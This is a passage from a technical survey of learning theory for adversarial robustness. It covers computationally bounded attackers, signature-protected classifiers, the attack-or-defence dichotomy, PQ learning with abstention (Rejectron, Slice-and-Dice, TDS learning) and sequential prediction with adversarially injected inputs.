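The hardness results above limit the learner, but robust risk places no limit on the attacker. It counts an error at x whenever U(x) contains a bad point, even if no computer could find it. Cryptography relies on the difference between an attack existing and an attacker being able to find it. A scheme that encrypts long messages with a short key is insecure against an attacker with unlimited time, but it protects messages well because real attackers have limited time. If classifiers can benefit in the same way, robust risk overstates the danger from real attackers.

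### A classifier protected by signatures

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, by Sanjam Garg and colleagues, gives a task where limiting the attacker's computation helps. The attacker receives a new example (x, y), may query the classifier, and wins by changing at most b bits of x so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The classifier may also answer "tampered", which counts as an error if the input is unaltered but makes the attacker lose if it is altered. The computational risk is the highest winning probability of any polynomial-time attacker.

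The construction uses digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can efficiently sign a new message without the private key. Take any task with a classifier h that has ordinary error α and is vulnerable to changes of b bits. The new task produces its examples as follows:

1. Draw (x, y) from the old task and generate a fresh pair of keys.
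2. Sign x with the private key, and discard that key.
3. Output x, the signature and the public key, with the label y. An error-correcting code protects the public key.

The new classifier answers h(x) if the signature is valid and "tampered" otherwise. An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new x, and the code prevents the attacker from switching to another key without changing a fixed fraction of the bits. Every polynomial-time attacker therefore wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited time can forge the signature and wins at least as often as against h.

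Suppose that changing 10 bits fools h, the signature has 512 bits, and the code corrects 10,000 errors. An efficient attacker then fails even with 10,000 changes, while a computationally unbounded attacker needs at most 522 changes. The proof assumes that short signatures exist, which follows if some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert.

An efficient attacker can still make this classifier refuse any input by changing one bit of x, which is a problem when an answer is required, as when a car reads a road sign. Garg and colleagues therefore give another task, in which the classifier must always answer 0 or 1. Each input contains n copies of a string. The label is 1 if the string is a valid signature of the rest of the input and 0 otherwise, and the classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. Its risk is negligible against polynomial-time attackers but 1/2 against unbounded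 attackers, because they can forge one copy in every input labeled 0.

The gap in this task comes from the classifier. A majority vote over the copies would also withstand unbounded attackers, because the allowed changes reach fewer than half of the copies. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerable classifier does not rule out a robust one for the same task. To get a stronger result, they add signatures to a task that no efficient learner can learn robustly. Every polynomial-time learner then fails against unbounded attackers, although a classifier with low computational risk exists.

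### Why the task is artificial, and why it needs hardness

All the protection comes from the signatures. Protecting photographs this way would require a camera to sign each picture before an attacker could alter it, and the network that labels the picture would be no more robust than before. Garg and colleagues describe their task as a modified version of a natural one. They leave open whether classifiers for natural problems, such as image classification, can be more robust to attackers with limited computation than to attackers with unlimited computation.

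They also prove that no such gap can exist without computational hardness. Suppose a learner's classifiers have risk at most α against polynomial-time attackers and at least β against unbounded ones, with β noticeably larger than α. Suppose also that a program can efficiently draw examples and check whether a change is within the limit. The proof turns attacks into logic puzzles:

1. Train a classifier f and draw a new example (x, y).
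2. Write a Boolean formula that has a solution exactly when some allowed x′ has f(x′) ≠ y.
3. The formula has a solution with probability at least β. An efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α, because each solution is a successful attack.
4. Combine many such formulas to widen the gap, until almost every combined formula has a solution but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

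Problems in NP would then be hard on average, not just in the worst case. If P = NP, efficient attackers do essentially as well as unbounded ones on every such task. It is an open question whether a gap between the two kinds of attacker would also imply that one-way functions exist.

### Distributions on which the limit does not help

For some distributions, limiting the attacker's computing time makes almost no difference. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) show this in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* for product distributions, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent, using the exact-in-the-ball definition of error. If a classifier has constant ordinary error, a polynomial-time attacker can make it err on almost every input by changing on the order of √n coordinates. Concentration had already implied that such errors exist nearby, but not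 that an attacker could find them efficiently.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends this to classifiers with much smaller ordinary error. If the error is ε, an attacker running in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ succeeds on a fraction 1 − δ of inputs by changing on the order of √(n · ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates. Up to a constant factor, this is the best general bound even for attackers with unlimited computation. With n = 10,000, ε = δ = 1% and the constant set to 1, the attacker changes about 303 coordinates, or 3% of the input.

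This theorem does not apply to the signature tasks because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent either, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

### One attack for all defenders, or one defence for all attackers

These papers limit the attacker and keep the altered input close to the original. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit both sides and let the attacker submit any input at all. The results here are those of the paper's October 2026 version. It measures each side by the size of its circuit (the number of logic gates), which is roughly its running time. The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious. For single inputs, the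 two central definitions are:

- A *transferable attack* is one procedure that works against every defender up to a given size, without seeing any model. Each such defender answers the attack's inputs wrongly with at least a set probability, and flags them almost as often as natural inputs.
- An *adversarial defence* publishes a model with low ordinary error and a flagging rule, but keeps the rule's random choices private. For every attacker up to a given size, either the model answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

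Even if no attack transfers to all defenders, there may be no single defender that withstands every attack, because each attack may fail against a different defender. Suppose there are three attacks and three defenders, and attack 1 fools only defender 1, attack 2 only defender 2, and attack 3 only defender 3. Every attack then fails against some defender, but none of the defenders withstands all three attacks. Choosing one of the three defenders uniformly at random limits any given attack to a one-in-three chance of success.

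For classification, a large enough difference in resources rules out the case where neither exists. Gluch and colleagues prove that if a learner of size √S/(4 log S) can learn a task, and its classifiers are no more expensive than S to evaluate, at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size on the order of S that works against defenders of size up to √S/log S, or
- an adversarial defence of size on the order of S that withstands attackers of size up to 3√S/(4 log S).

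The stronger side thus needs roughly the square of its opponent's resources. This result needs no cryptographic assumption. The proof treats the interaction as a zero-sum game:

1. The players are all attackers and all defenders of size about √S/log S. The defender's payoff is a weighted sum of the probability of a correct answer and the difference in flag rates between the attacker's inputs and natural ones.
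2. By von Neumann's min-max theorem the game has a value, which each side can secure by choosing randomly among its circuits. A random choice among on the order of √S circuits is enough to come close. Together these circuits have a size on the order of S, which is where the quadratic gap comes from.
3. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture keeps both parts of the payoff small against every small defender, so it is a transferable attack.
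4. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary learned classifier f. A private coin decides whether the rule flags whatever the defender's mixture flags, or flags inputs on which the mixture and f disagree. If an attacker fools f but not the mixture, the two disagree more often than on natural inputs, and the flag rate reveals the attack.

The argument settles each input length separately, so it guarantees only that one of the two options works for at least half of the input lengths, in a limiting sense. One row of the paper's table of parameters, for a learner with 1% error and 99% confidence, gives:

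| Option | Guarantee | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Error rate of every small defender | at least 10% |
| Attack | Difference in flag rates | less than 1 percentage point |
| Defence | Error rate of the published model under attack | less than 25% |
| Defence | Otherwise, difference in flag rates | at least 0.005 percentage points |

The last value is very weak. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, it takes about 100 million inputs to reduce the sampling noise in the flag rate to 0.005 percentage points. The definition also sets no limit on how often the rule flags natural inputs, so a defence that satisfies it may be unusable.

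The sizes are also far too large to be practical. Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹ operations to train their most robust CIFAR-10 network. If √S/(4 log S) has to be at least that large, S must be at least on the order of 10⁴⁷.

The result sharpens an earlier trichotomy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) showed that every learning task has a transferable attack, a defence or a watermark, which lets whoever trained a model prove ownership. At a quadratic gap, the watermark is unnecessary, and both remaining options occur. In the newer paper, Głuch and colleagues construct a task with a transferable attack from ordinary public-key encryption, whereas the earlier paper needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. They also give a defence for thresholds on uniformly distributed whole numbers that works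 against attackers of any size.

### When computing after the input arrives helps

The defence in step 4 relies on each input having only one correct label. In a generative task, such as writing text, two different answers can both be valid, so disagreement doesn't imply an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is somewhat less than quadratic.

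In this task, every input contains a certificate that someone has carried out ℓ steps of a long sequential computation. A valid answer certifies at least ℓ + √ℓ steps. Encryption hides ℓ in half of the natural inputs. Ignoring factors polynomial in the input length, they prove two things about a defender who spends computation S on training:

- If the defender publishes a fixed model that costs E to evaluate, with E much smaller than √S, it is not an adversarial defence, even against attackers of size about √S · E.
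- If the defender may compute for about √S more steps after seeing the input, it withstands every attacker of size on the order of S.

A fixed model can only contain certificates for work done during training, and an attacker can find a point they don't cover. A defender who computes after seeing the input can start from the certificate in it, and for ℓ = 10¹² a million further steps are enough. This defender also rules out a transferable attack, because it needs no trained model and no attacker of size S fools it. In a parallel theorem, the defender uses extra data instead of extra computing time. With a million training examples, a defender who draws 4,000 more after seeing the input withstands polynomial-time attackers who see up to 250,000 examples, and no published model does.

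Both theorems assume identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which any name can serve as a public key. The theorem about time also needs problems that parallel computers cannot solve much faster than sequential ones, and short proofs of correct computation that a program can extend step by step. The √S in that theorem is more precisely S^(1/(2η)), where η < 1 measures how well the sequential problem resists parallel computing. The theorem about data instead uses signatures, and succinct zero-knowledge proofs to show that someone holds many signatures without revealing them.

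Gluch and colleagues present the theorems as formal evidence that computation at the time of use can improve robustness, as experiments with reasoning language models had suggested in 2025. The theorems are only loosely connected to those experiments, because the defender runs a separate certified computation and doesn't use the trained model. The experimental evidence is also mixed. Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several defences that use computation at test time to protect image classifiers, and in 2022 reported that none improved on fixed models once the attacks were adapted to the defence.

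This kind of separation is impossible for classification, because a defender can publish a fixed model and do the later computation inside the private flagging rule. The result is an adversarial defence of about the same total size. It is not known whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence below the quadratic gap, or whether every learnable generative task has one of them at some larger polynomial gap.

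## What can be guaranteed on arbitrary test inputs if the classifier may abstain?

Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input and let the defender flag suspicious ones. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues had already asked how many examples a learner needs under similar rules. They drop the perturbation set and allow any test input, which covers cases that no limit on pixel changes can. For example, people who post explicit images get past automatic filters with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A lung scan classifier trained before 2019 had no cases of COVID-19 in its training data.

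In return, the classifier may be selective, meaning it can abstain on some inputs instead of labeling them. Abstention is unavoidable here. For example, if all the training examples are copies of one input, they give no information about the labels of other inputs.

### Why the learner has to see the test inputs

The option to abstain does not by itself guarantee low error on arbitrary test inputs. Suppose a selective classifier errs on only 0.1% of natural inputs. An attacker who finds one of these errors can submit the same input a thousand times, and every answer will be wrong. An abstention rule fixed before the learner sees the test inputs prevents this only if the classifier makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. For many hypothesis classes, such a rule would have to reject almost every input.

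Suppose the true classifier assigns label 1 to points inside an interval on the line and label 0 to all other points. If the training examples are 1, 2, 8 and 9 with label 0, and 4, 5 and 6 with label 1, then the ends of the interval lie between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 8. A classifier can avoid errors on every test input by abstaining in these two gaps.

Now suppose the training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all with label 0. The true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, so the label of every new point is uncertain. A classifier that abstains on every uncertain point would reject nearly all inputs, even natural ones. But if the classifier answers 0 in the gap that contains the true interval, an attacker can place every test input inside that interval.

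The learner can avoid both outcomes by looking at the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose there are twelve:

1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5

The true interval contains no training example, so it fits inside one gap between neighboring training examples. Four test inputs lie between 4 and 5, and every other gap has one. If the learner abstains between 4 and 5 and predicts 0 elsewhere, it makes at most one error, wherever the interval is. None of the four rejected inputs looks unusual by itself, but having four in one gap is suspicious.

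Rejecting gaps causes few abstentions on natural data. With n training examples, a gap contains on average about 1/n of the probability. If the learner rejects every gap that contains more than a share ε of the test inputs, it rejects fewer than 1/ε gaps, which together contain about 1/(εn) of the natural inputs, ignoring logarithms. For n = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the error and abstention rates are both about 1%. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more abstentions, and the two rates are equal at ε = 1/√n.

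### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a general model called PQ learning. Let F be a class of VC dimension d that contains the true labelling c. The learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set A of inputs that it accepts. For all P, Q and c, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

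Pr [ x in A and h(x) ≠ c(x) ] (x from Q) + Pr [ x not in A ] (x from P) ≤ ε.

The label that counts is the true label of the submitted input, as in the exact-in-the-ball definition.

The definition counts abstentions under P because no learner can limit them under Q. If P and Q do not overlap, the learner may have to reject everything. The total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap, gives a bound:

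abstentions under Q ≤ abstentions under P + total variation distance.

This holds because an input drawn from P can be changed, with probability equal to the distance, so that the result follows Q. The classifier abstains on the result only if it abstains on the original input or the input has changed. If it abstains on 1% of inputs from P and the distance is 0.1, it abstains on at most 11% of inputs from Q.

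This bound can be loose. Suppose the training data are spread equally over 100 mushroom species, and the test data equally over nine of those and one new species. The distance is 0.91, but a learner that accepts every training species rejects only the new one, which is 10% of the test data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also study a stronger attacker in what they call the transductive model, where the learner has to label one given test set:

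1. The learner trains h on n labelled examples from P.
2. Nature draws n test inputs from P.
3. A white-box attacker, who knows the training data, the true labelling, h and the learner's code, replaces any number of these inputs with anything.
4. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels and chooses which inputs to accept.

The learner must make few errors on the altered test set and accept all but a small fraction ε of the inputs drawn from the natural distribution. If the attacker alters 30% of the test set, the learner therefore abstains on at most a 0.3 + ε fraction of it.

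### Rejectron

One algorithm, Rejectron, works in both models. It assumes an exact method for empirical risk minimization (ERM) over F:

1. It trains h on the labelled examples. Since F contains the true labelling, h makes no training errors.
2. Among the classifiers in F that agree with h on every training example, it finds the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, it rejects every point where the two differ and returns to step 2.
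4. Otherwise it stops and accepts all remaining points.

In the example with the whole numbers from 1 to 10, h answers 0 everywhere. With ε = 10%, step 2 finds an interval such as [4.2, 4.8], which disagrees with h on four of the twelve test inputs, and Rejectron rejects all inputs in it. Any remaining interval without training examples contains at most one accepted test input, or about 8% of the twelve, which is below ε, so the algorithm stops.

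The errors are few because the true labelling is a candidate in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set. The abstentions are few because the rejected region is simple and contains no training example. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the region depends on at most about 1/ε classifiers from F. By VC theory, its probability under P is therefore of order d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors.

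Step 2 needs only one call to ERM. The learner gives ERM n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. The copies make a single training error count for more than errors on all the test inputs together.

Rejectron also avoids the earlier impossibility result for dictators, where the attacker flips one of two bits that are equal in every training string. The two possible true functions agree on all the training data and disagree on every attacked string, so Rejectron rejects every attacked string but no natural strings.

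### Why arbitrary inputs cost more data

In the transductive model, errors and abstentions are each at most

√( 2d · log₂(2n) / n ) + log₂(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, n = 12,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 15.6%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 145,000 examples, while a classical bound of the same kind for ordinary learning needs about 5,600.

Up to logarithms, the rate √(d/n) is the best possible. The proof uses functions on the whole numbers that equal 1 at exactly d points. For d = 2 and n = 10,000, P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 80,000 and Q over the numbers from 1 to 400. The true function equals 1 at two random points among the first 400. With probability at least 1/2, at least 200 of these 400 numbers and at least one of the two special points are missing from the training set. The learner has three options for the unseen numbers:

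- If it abstains, it rejects at least 200 of 80,000 inputs under P, or 0.25%.
- If it answers 0, it errs on at least one of 400 inputs under Q, also 0.25%.
- If it answers 1, it errs on nearly half of Q.

Mixing these options does not help, because the learner cannot tell the unseen numbers apart. In ordinary learning the rate d/n would be 0.02%. The difference arises because Q concentrates on a region that makes up only 0.5% of P, so each error there counts 200 times as much under Q. More unlabelled data would not help, because the learner would face the same choice even if it knew Q exactly.

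The number of examples needed is therefore of order d/ε², compared with d/ε for the 2026 learners that know the perturbation set. At ε = 1%, that is 100 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Charging a fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recover the faster rate by changing the objective. An error costs 1, an abstention costs a fixed amount α, and the learner minimizes its average cost on the test set. For each test input it chooses a probability of abstaining, so that the total cost is as low as possible for the worst labelling in F that fits the training data. With n training and n test inputs, the expected cost is at most

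α · (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

For d = 10, n = 12,000, α = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, this is 2% for the shift plus 2.5% for learning. The learner does essentially as well as if it knew P and Q. Against a white-box attacker, the share of altered test inputs replaces the distance.

This does not contradict the lower bound, because only abstentions on the test set count against the learner. In the example with 400 numbers, the distance between P and Q is 0.995, so the bound allows the learner to abstain on nearly every test input.

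### When no classifier in the class is perfect

PQ learning becomes much harder if F does not contain the true labelling. Suppose some classifier in F has error at most η under both P and Q. An ordinary agnostic learner could approach error η, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and abstentions must total at least √(η/8) in some cases.

Suppose η = 2%, ten special inputs each have probability 1% under P, and every training label is 0. The best classifier labels one special input, unknown to the learner, as 1 and everything else as 0, so its error under P is 1%. Q is uniform over the ten special inputs, and this classifier makes no errors on Q. A learner that answers 0 on all ten has 10% error under Q, while one that abstains on all ten rejects 10% of P.

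With a lower weight on the training examples, Rejectron has an error of at most 2√(2η) + 2η and an abstention rate of at most 4√(2η), plus terms that vanish as n grows. For η = 2%, these bounds are 44% and 80%, which is nearly useless. For η = 0.02%, they are 4% and 8%. The guarantee is therefore useful only for tasks that a classifier in F can solve almost perfectly. The learner also has to know η in advance.

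### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images. Half of each set consisted of new lowercase letters. The other half was:

- **Repeated errors:** for each letter, the attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 near-copies, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256.
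- **Capitals:** uppercase versions of the same eight letters.

The experiments used the simplest form of a Rejectron variant that ignores labels, not Rejectron itself. This form trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever looks like a test input. On both test sets, a suitable threshold gave few errors on accepted test images and few rejections of natural letters.

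For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from the training data alone:

| Test inputs | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate presumably covers only the repeated images, since it is too high for a set in which half the images are natural letters. SelectiveNet handled the capitals well but not the repeated images, as the theory predicts. But thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to spot. The experiment did not include an attacker who spreads the errors out to evade the detector, and the guarantee for exact ERM does not cover a trained neural network.

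Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, list three obstacles to using Rejectron in practice. It handles only two classes, each search needs on the order of n² examples, and nothing in it controls overfitting. Instead of copying training examples, they give each of the m test inputs 1/(m + 1) the weight of a training example, so disagreeing with h on all the test inputs counts for less than avoiding one training error.

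A flexible network can learn to disagree with h on almost any small set of inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on fresh natural inputs and raise an alarm only if the disagreement on the test set is larger than on those inputs. On images and tabular data, this outperformed earlier tests for distribution shift, particularly with as few as ten test inputs. The method warns about the test set as a whole, whereas Rejectron decides whether to abstain on each input.

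### Between ordinary and agnostic learning

Rejectron is computationally hard to run because it uses ERM on an artificial dataset with contradictory labels. This is an agnostic learning problem, which is intractable even for halfspaces. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that PQ learning requires only a weaker tool, a reliable learner. A reliable learner must almost never answer 1 on an example labelled 0, while finding nearly as many of the examples labelled 1 as the best classifier in F that never makes that mistake.

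Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h and splits the inputs into those that h labels 0 and those that h labels 1.
2. In the part labelled 0, it mixes training examples, with their true labels, and test inputs, all labelled 1.
3. It runs the reliable learner on this mixture and rejects the region where the resulting classifier answers 1. This region contains many test inputs but almost no training examples.
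4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the learner finds no sizeable region, and then treats the part labelled 1 in the same way with the labels reversed.

The split in step 1 is essential. Consider halfspaces through the origin, with training inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and additional test inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1). The learner should reject the additional inputs, but no such halfspace separates them from the training inputs, because a halfspace through the origin gives opposite points opposite labels. After the split, each part has only one training input and one additional input, which a halfspace can separate.

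Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner. The two problems are therefore computationally equivalent, and two classes show where they stand:

- **Parities** are easy to PQ-learn. The learner accepts a string only if it is a sum, bit by bit modulo 2, of training strings, because the training labels then determine its label. If 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then 101 must have label 1. Agnostic learning of parities is believed to be hard.
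- **Conjunctions** are easy to learn in the ordinary model, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. Each conjunction in such a formula is false on every negative example, and in a formula with 20 of them, at least one is true on 5% of the positive examples. A reliable learner could find a classifier almost as good, and boosting would do the rest. Whether DNF formulas are efficiently learnable has been an open question since 1984.

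If the usual beliefs about these problems are right, PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning and easier than agnostic learning.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Testable distribution shift (TDS) learning, which Adam Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2024, seems to require less than PQ learning. The learner either rejects the entire test set or returns a classifier with error at most ε on Q, and it must accept if P = Q. Every PQ learner gives a TDS learner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), when both learners must work for all distributions.

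Suppose a TDS learner uses m test inputs. If it accepts, its classifier can answer everywhere. If it rejects, the reduction turns the rejection into information about individual inputs:

1. Start with m inputs from P, which the learner accepts with probability at least 99%, and replace them one at a time with inputs from Q. If the learner rejects sets from Q at least 2% of the time, the acceptance probability falls by at least one percentage point in total.
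2. At least one replacement must account for 1/m of this fall. The learner's answer at that step is therefore a weak test of whether a single input comes from P or Q.
3. Use the weak test to send inputs down different branches, and run the TDS learner again on the inputs that reach each branch.
4. Stop when the TDS learner accepts a branch or when nearly all of the inputs there come from one distribution. Use the learner's classifier on accepted branches, reject branches dominated by Q, and give any answer on branches dominated by P, which rarely occur under Q.

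Standard boosting would not work here because it reweights the inputs. The TDS learner could then accept the reweighted test set and return a classifier that is accurate only for those weights.

The equivalence implies that TDS learning halfspaces is as hard as PQ learning them, even if the classes have a margin. Efficient learners therefore need either more information about the labels or an assumption about the training inputs.

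### Efficient learners

For halfspaces, a learner can guarantee that every answer it gives is right if it can make membership queries, which ask for the labels of inputs of its own choosing. With all inputs and the true weight vector w scaled to length 1, the learner uses queries to find an estimate ŵ within distance 0.1 of w. It answers only when |⟨ŵ,x⟩| ≥ 0.2 and abstains otherwise. Since ⟨w,x⟩ differs from ⟨ŵ,x⟩ by at most 0.1, the two have the same sign whenever the learner answers, so the answer is right.

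If most training inputs lie close to the boundary, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that gives a sizeable share of them a large margin. It then repeats this on the remaining inputs. The learner makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, so an attacker has none to repeat, and the learner doesn't need to see the test set.

Assumptions about the training inputs also help, even when the test inputs are arbitrary. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners of this kind. If the training inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions and a halfspace labels them perfectly, the running time is d^O(log 1/ε). The algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial p whose square has a much higher average on the test inputs than under the Gaussian. Nearly all inputs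 with a very large p² must then come from the shifted part of the test distribution, so the algorithm rejects them and searches again. Once no such polynomial remains, a classifier fitted to the training data by polynomial regression also works on the accepted test inputs.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) extended the approach to more classes. Its filter compares training and test averages of polynomials, separately on the inputs that the learned classifier labels 1 and those it labels 0. It rejects a region only if the test average exceeds the training average by a large factor. Requiring equal averages would be too strict. For example, if P is uniform on [−1, 1], Q is uniform on [0, 1] and the classifier answers 1 for x ≥ 0, it labels half of P and all of Q as 1, but nothing needs to be rejected.

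The table gives running times for constant error and abstention rates, with d the number of coordinates:

| Class | Training inputs | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial threshold functions | uniform bits | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | log-concave | none | polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform bits | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |

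The running time for DNF formulas essentially matches the classical running time for ordinary learning. If we ignore constants and the logarithms in the earlier bound, the new exponent is lower only for formulas of size above about 5,500.

### Conditions and side effects

All these guarantees assume that the labelling rule is the same in training and testing. Explicit images meet this condition as long as the law defines them by their content, but a change in the law could change the labels without changing the images. The unlabelled test inputs would look normal, so the learner would have no reason to abstain.

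The guarantees also allow the classifier to reject most of the test set. An attacker who controls 90% of a system's inputs can make it abstain on that 90%, although it must still answer nearly all of the natural ones. Abstaining is reasonable for a content filter with human reviewers, but not for a system that must always answer. A robust classifier is guaranteed to answer correctly under small perturbations, while a PQ learner may reject every altered input.

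Natural shifts can have the same effect. If the training data underrepresent a group of people, the classifier may abstain on that group far more often than on others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more representative data.

Except for the halfspace learner with queries, these methods need a batch of test inputs before they decide what to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter that must answer immediately could run the check once a day and remove images afterwards. This limits the damage from a repeated error but does not prevent it. Inputs that arrive one at a time need a different learning model.

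## What if inputs arrive one at a time and some are planted by an adversary?

A filter that must answer each input as it arrives cannot look at a whole test set first, as PQ learning requires. It may not have a clean training set either, if it learns from the same stream that an adversary can tamper with. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced the injection model for this situation. At the start, the adversary picks a clean distribution μ over inputs and a true classifier from a class F of VC dimension d, and cannot change either later. Each of T rounds then goes as follows:

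1. The adversary decides whether to plant an input. If it does, it may choose any input at all. Otherwise the input is a fresh draw from μ.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from. It answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the true label.

Planted inputs keep their true labels, so the adversary can mislead the learner only through its choice of inputs. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only in clean rounds. The learner never finds out which of its abstentions counted.

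*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. This saves time if the guess is right but wastes work if it is wrong. Abstaining means waiting to see which branch the program takes, as a conventional machine would. The goal is to speed up ordinary programs without letting a hostile program make the machine slower than a conventional one.

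### Between independent data and a hostile sequence

This model lies between two extremes, which thresholds on the line illustrate. If all T inputs are clean, a learner that uses any threshold consistent with past examples makes on the order of log T mistakes. If the adversary chooses every input and the learner must always answer, mistakes can grow in proportion to T, because thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can force these mistakes by repeatedly placing inputs in the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1.

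A learner that abstains in the gap and answers everywhere else makes no mistakes, and it rarely abstains on clean inputs. Among the first n clean inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the true threshold can lie in the gap left by the others. Clean inputs come in random order, so the n-th is one of these two with probability at most 2/n. Planted inputs can only narrow the gap, so however many the adversary plants, the learner abstains on at most about 28 clean inputs on average over a million rounds.

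For other classes, answering only when certain is too cautious, as in the earlier example of an interval hidden between whole numbers that all have label 0. A learner that instead answers 0 between neighbouring zeros makes at most one mistake there, because the mistake reveals where the interval is. Similarly, the learner in the general method answers when a mistake would rule out a large part of the remaining possible classifiers, and otherwise abstains.

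### A potential that limits both kinds of error

Let V be the set of classifiers that the learner has not yet ruled out, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. If the learner knows μ, it can compute these probabilities. Blanchard and colleagues combine them into a single measure of the remaining uncertainty, called a potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

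where β is a positive number that the learner chooses. For each input x the learner does the following:

1. It splits V into V₀ and V₁, the classifiers that answer 0 and 1 at x, and computes the potential of each.
2. If both potentials are above ¾ of Θ(V), it abstains.
3. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger potential.
4. If the answer is wrong, it discards every classifier that gave the same answer.

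Each mistake leaves the learner with the smaller part, so the potential falls to at most ¾ of its previous value. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the true classifier always remains in V. The learner therefore makes at most d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes.

To bound the abstentions, suppose V₀ and V₁ can each label a set of k inputs in every way. Then V can label those k inputs together with x in every way. The potentials of V₀ and V₁ therefore sum to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term for these sets of k + 1 inputs. When the learner abstains, the extra term must exceed ½Θ(V). For a clean x, however, its average is at most Θ(V)/β, because a set of k + 1 inputs has β times the weight of a set of k. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 2T/β.

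For d = 10 and T = β = one million, these bounds are about 480 mistakes and 2 clean abstentions. Goel and colleagues' 2023 method used one value of k at a time and restarted the mistake count for each. Its bounds are on the order of d²·log T mistakes, or about 1,400 here with the constant set to 1, and 6d = 60 clean abstentions. They conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear, and the combined potential achieves linear dependence.

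For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βg, where g is the share of clean inputs that fall in the gap. The learner can abstain only if g is below 1/β. While g is larger, the learner behaves much like a binary search that measures distance by probability under μ.

### Learning without knowing the clean distribution

A learner that doesn't know μ might estimate ρ_k from past inputs. A set of past inputs is undetermined if, however its inputs are labelled, some classifier in F gives those labels and fits all the other past examples. If the inputs are independent, the fraction of k-element sets that are undetermined would be a reasonable estimate. But the adversary can spoil it by planting many copies of an old input. No single copy is undetermined, since the other copies fix its label, so the fraction for k = 1 falls towards zero although μ and V have not changed.

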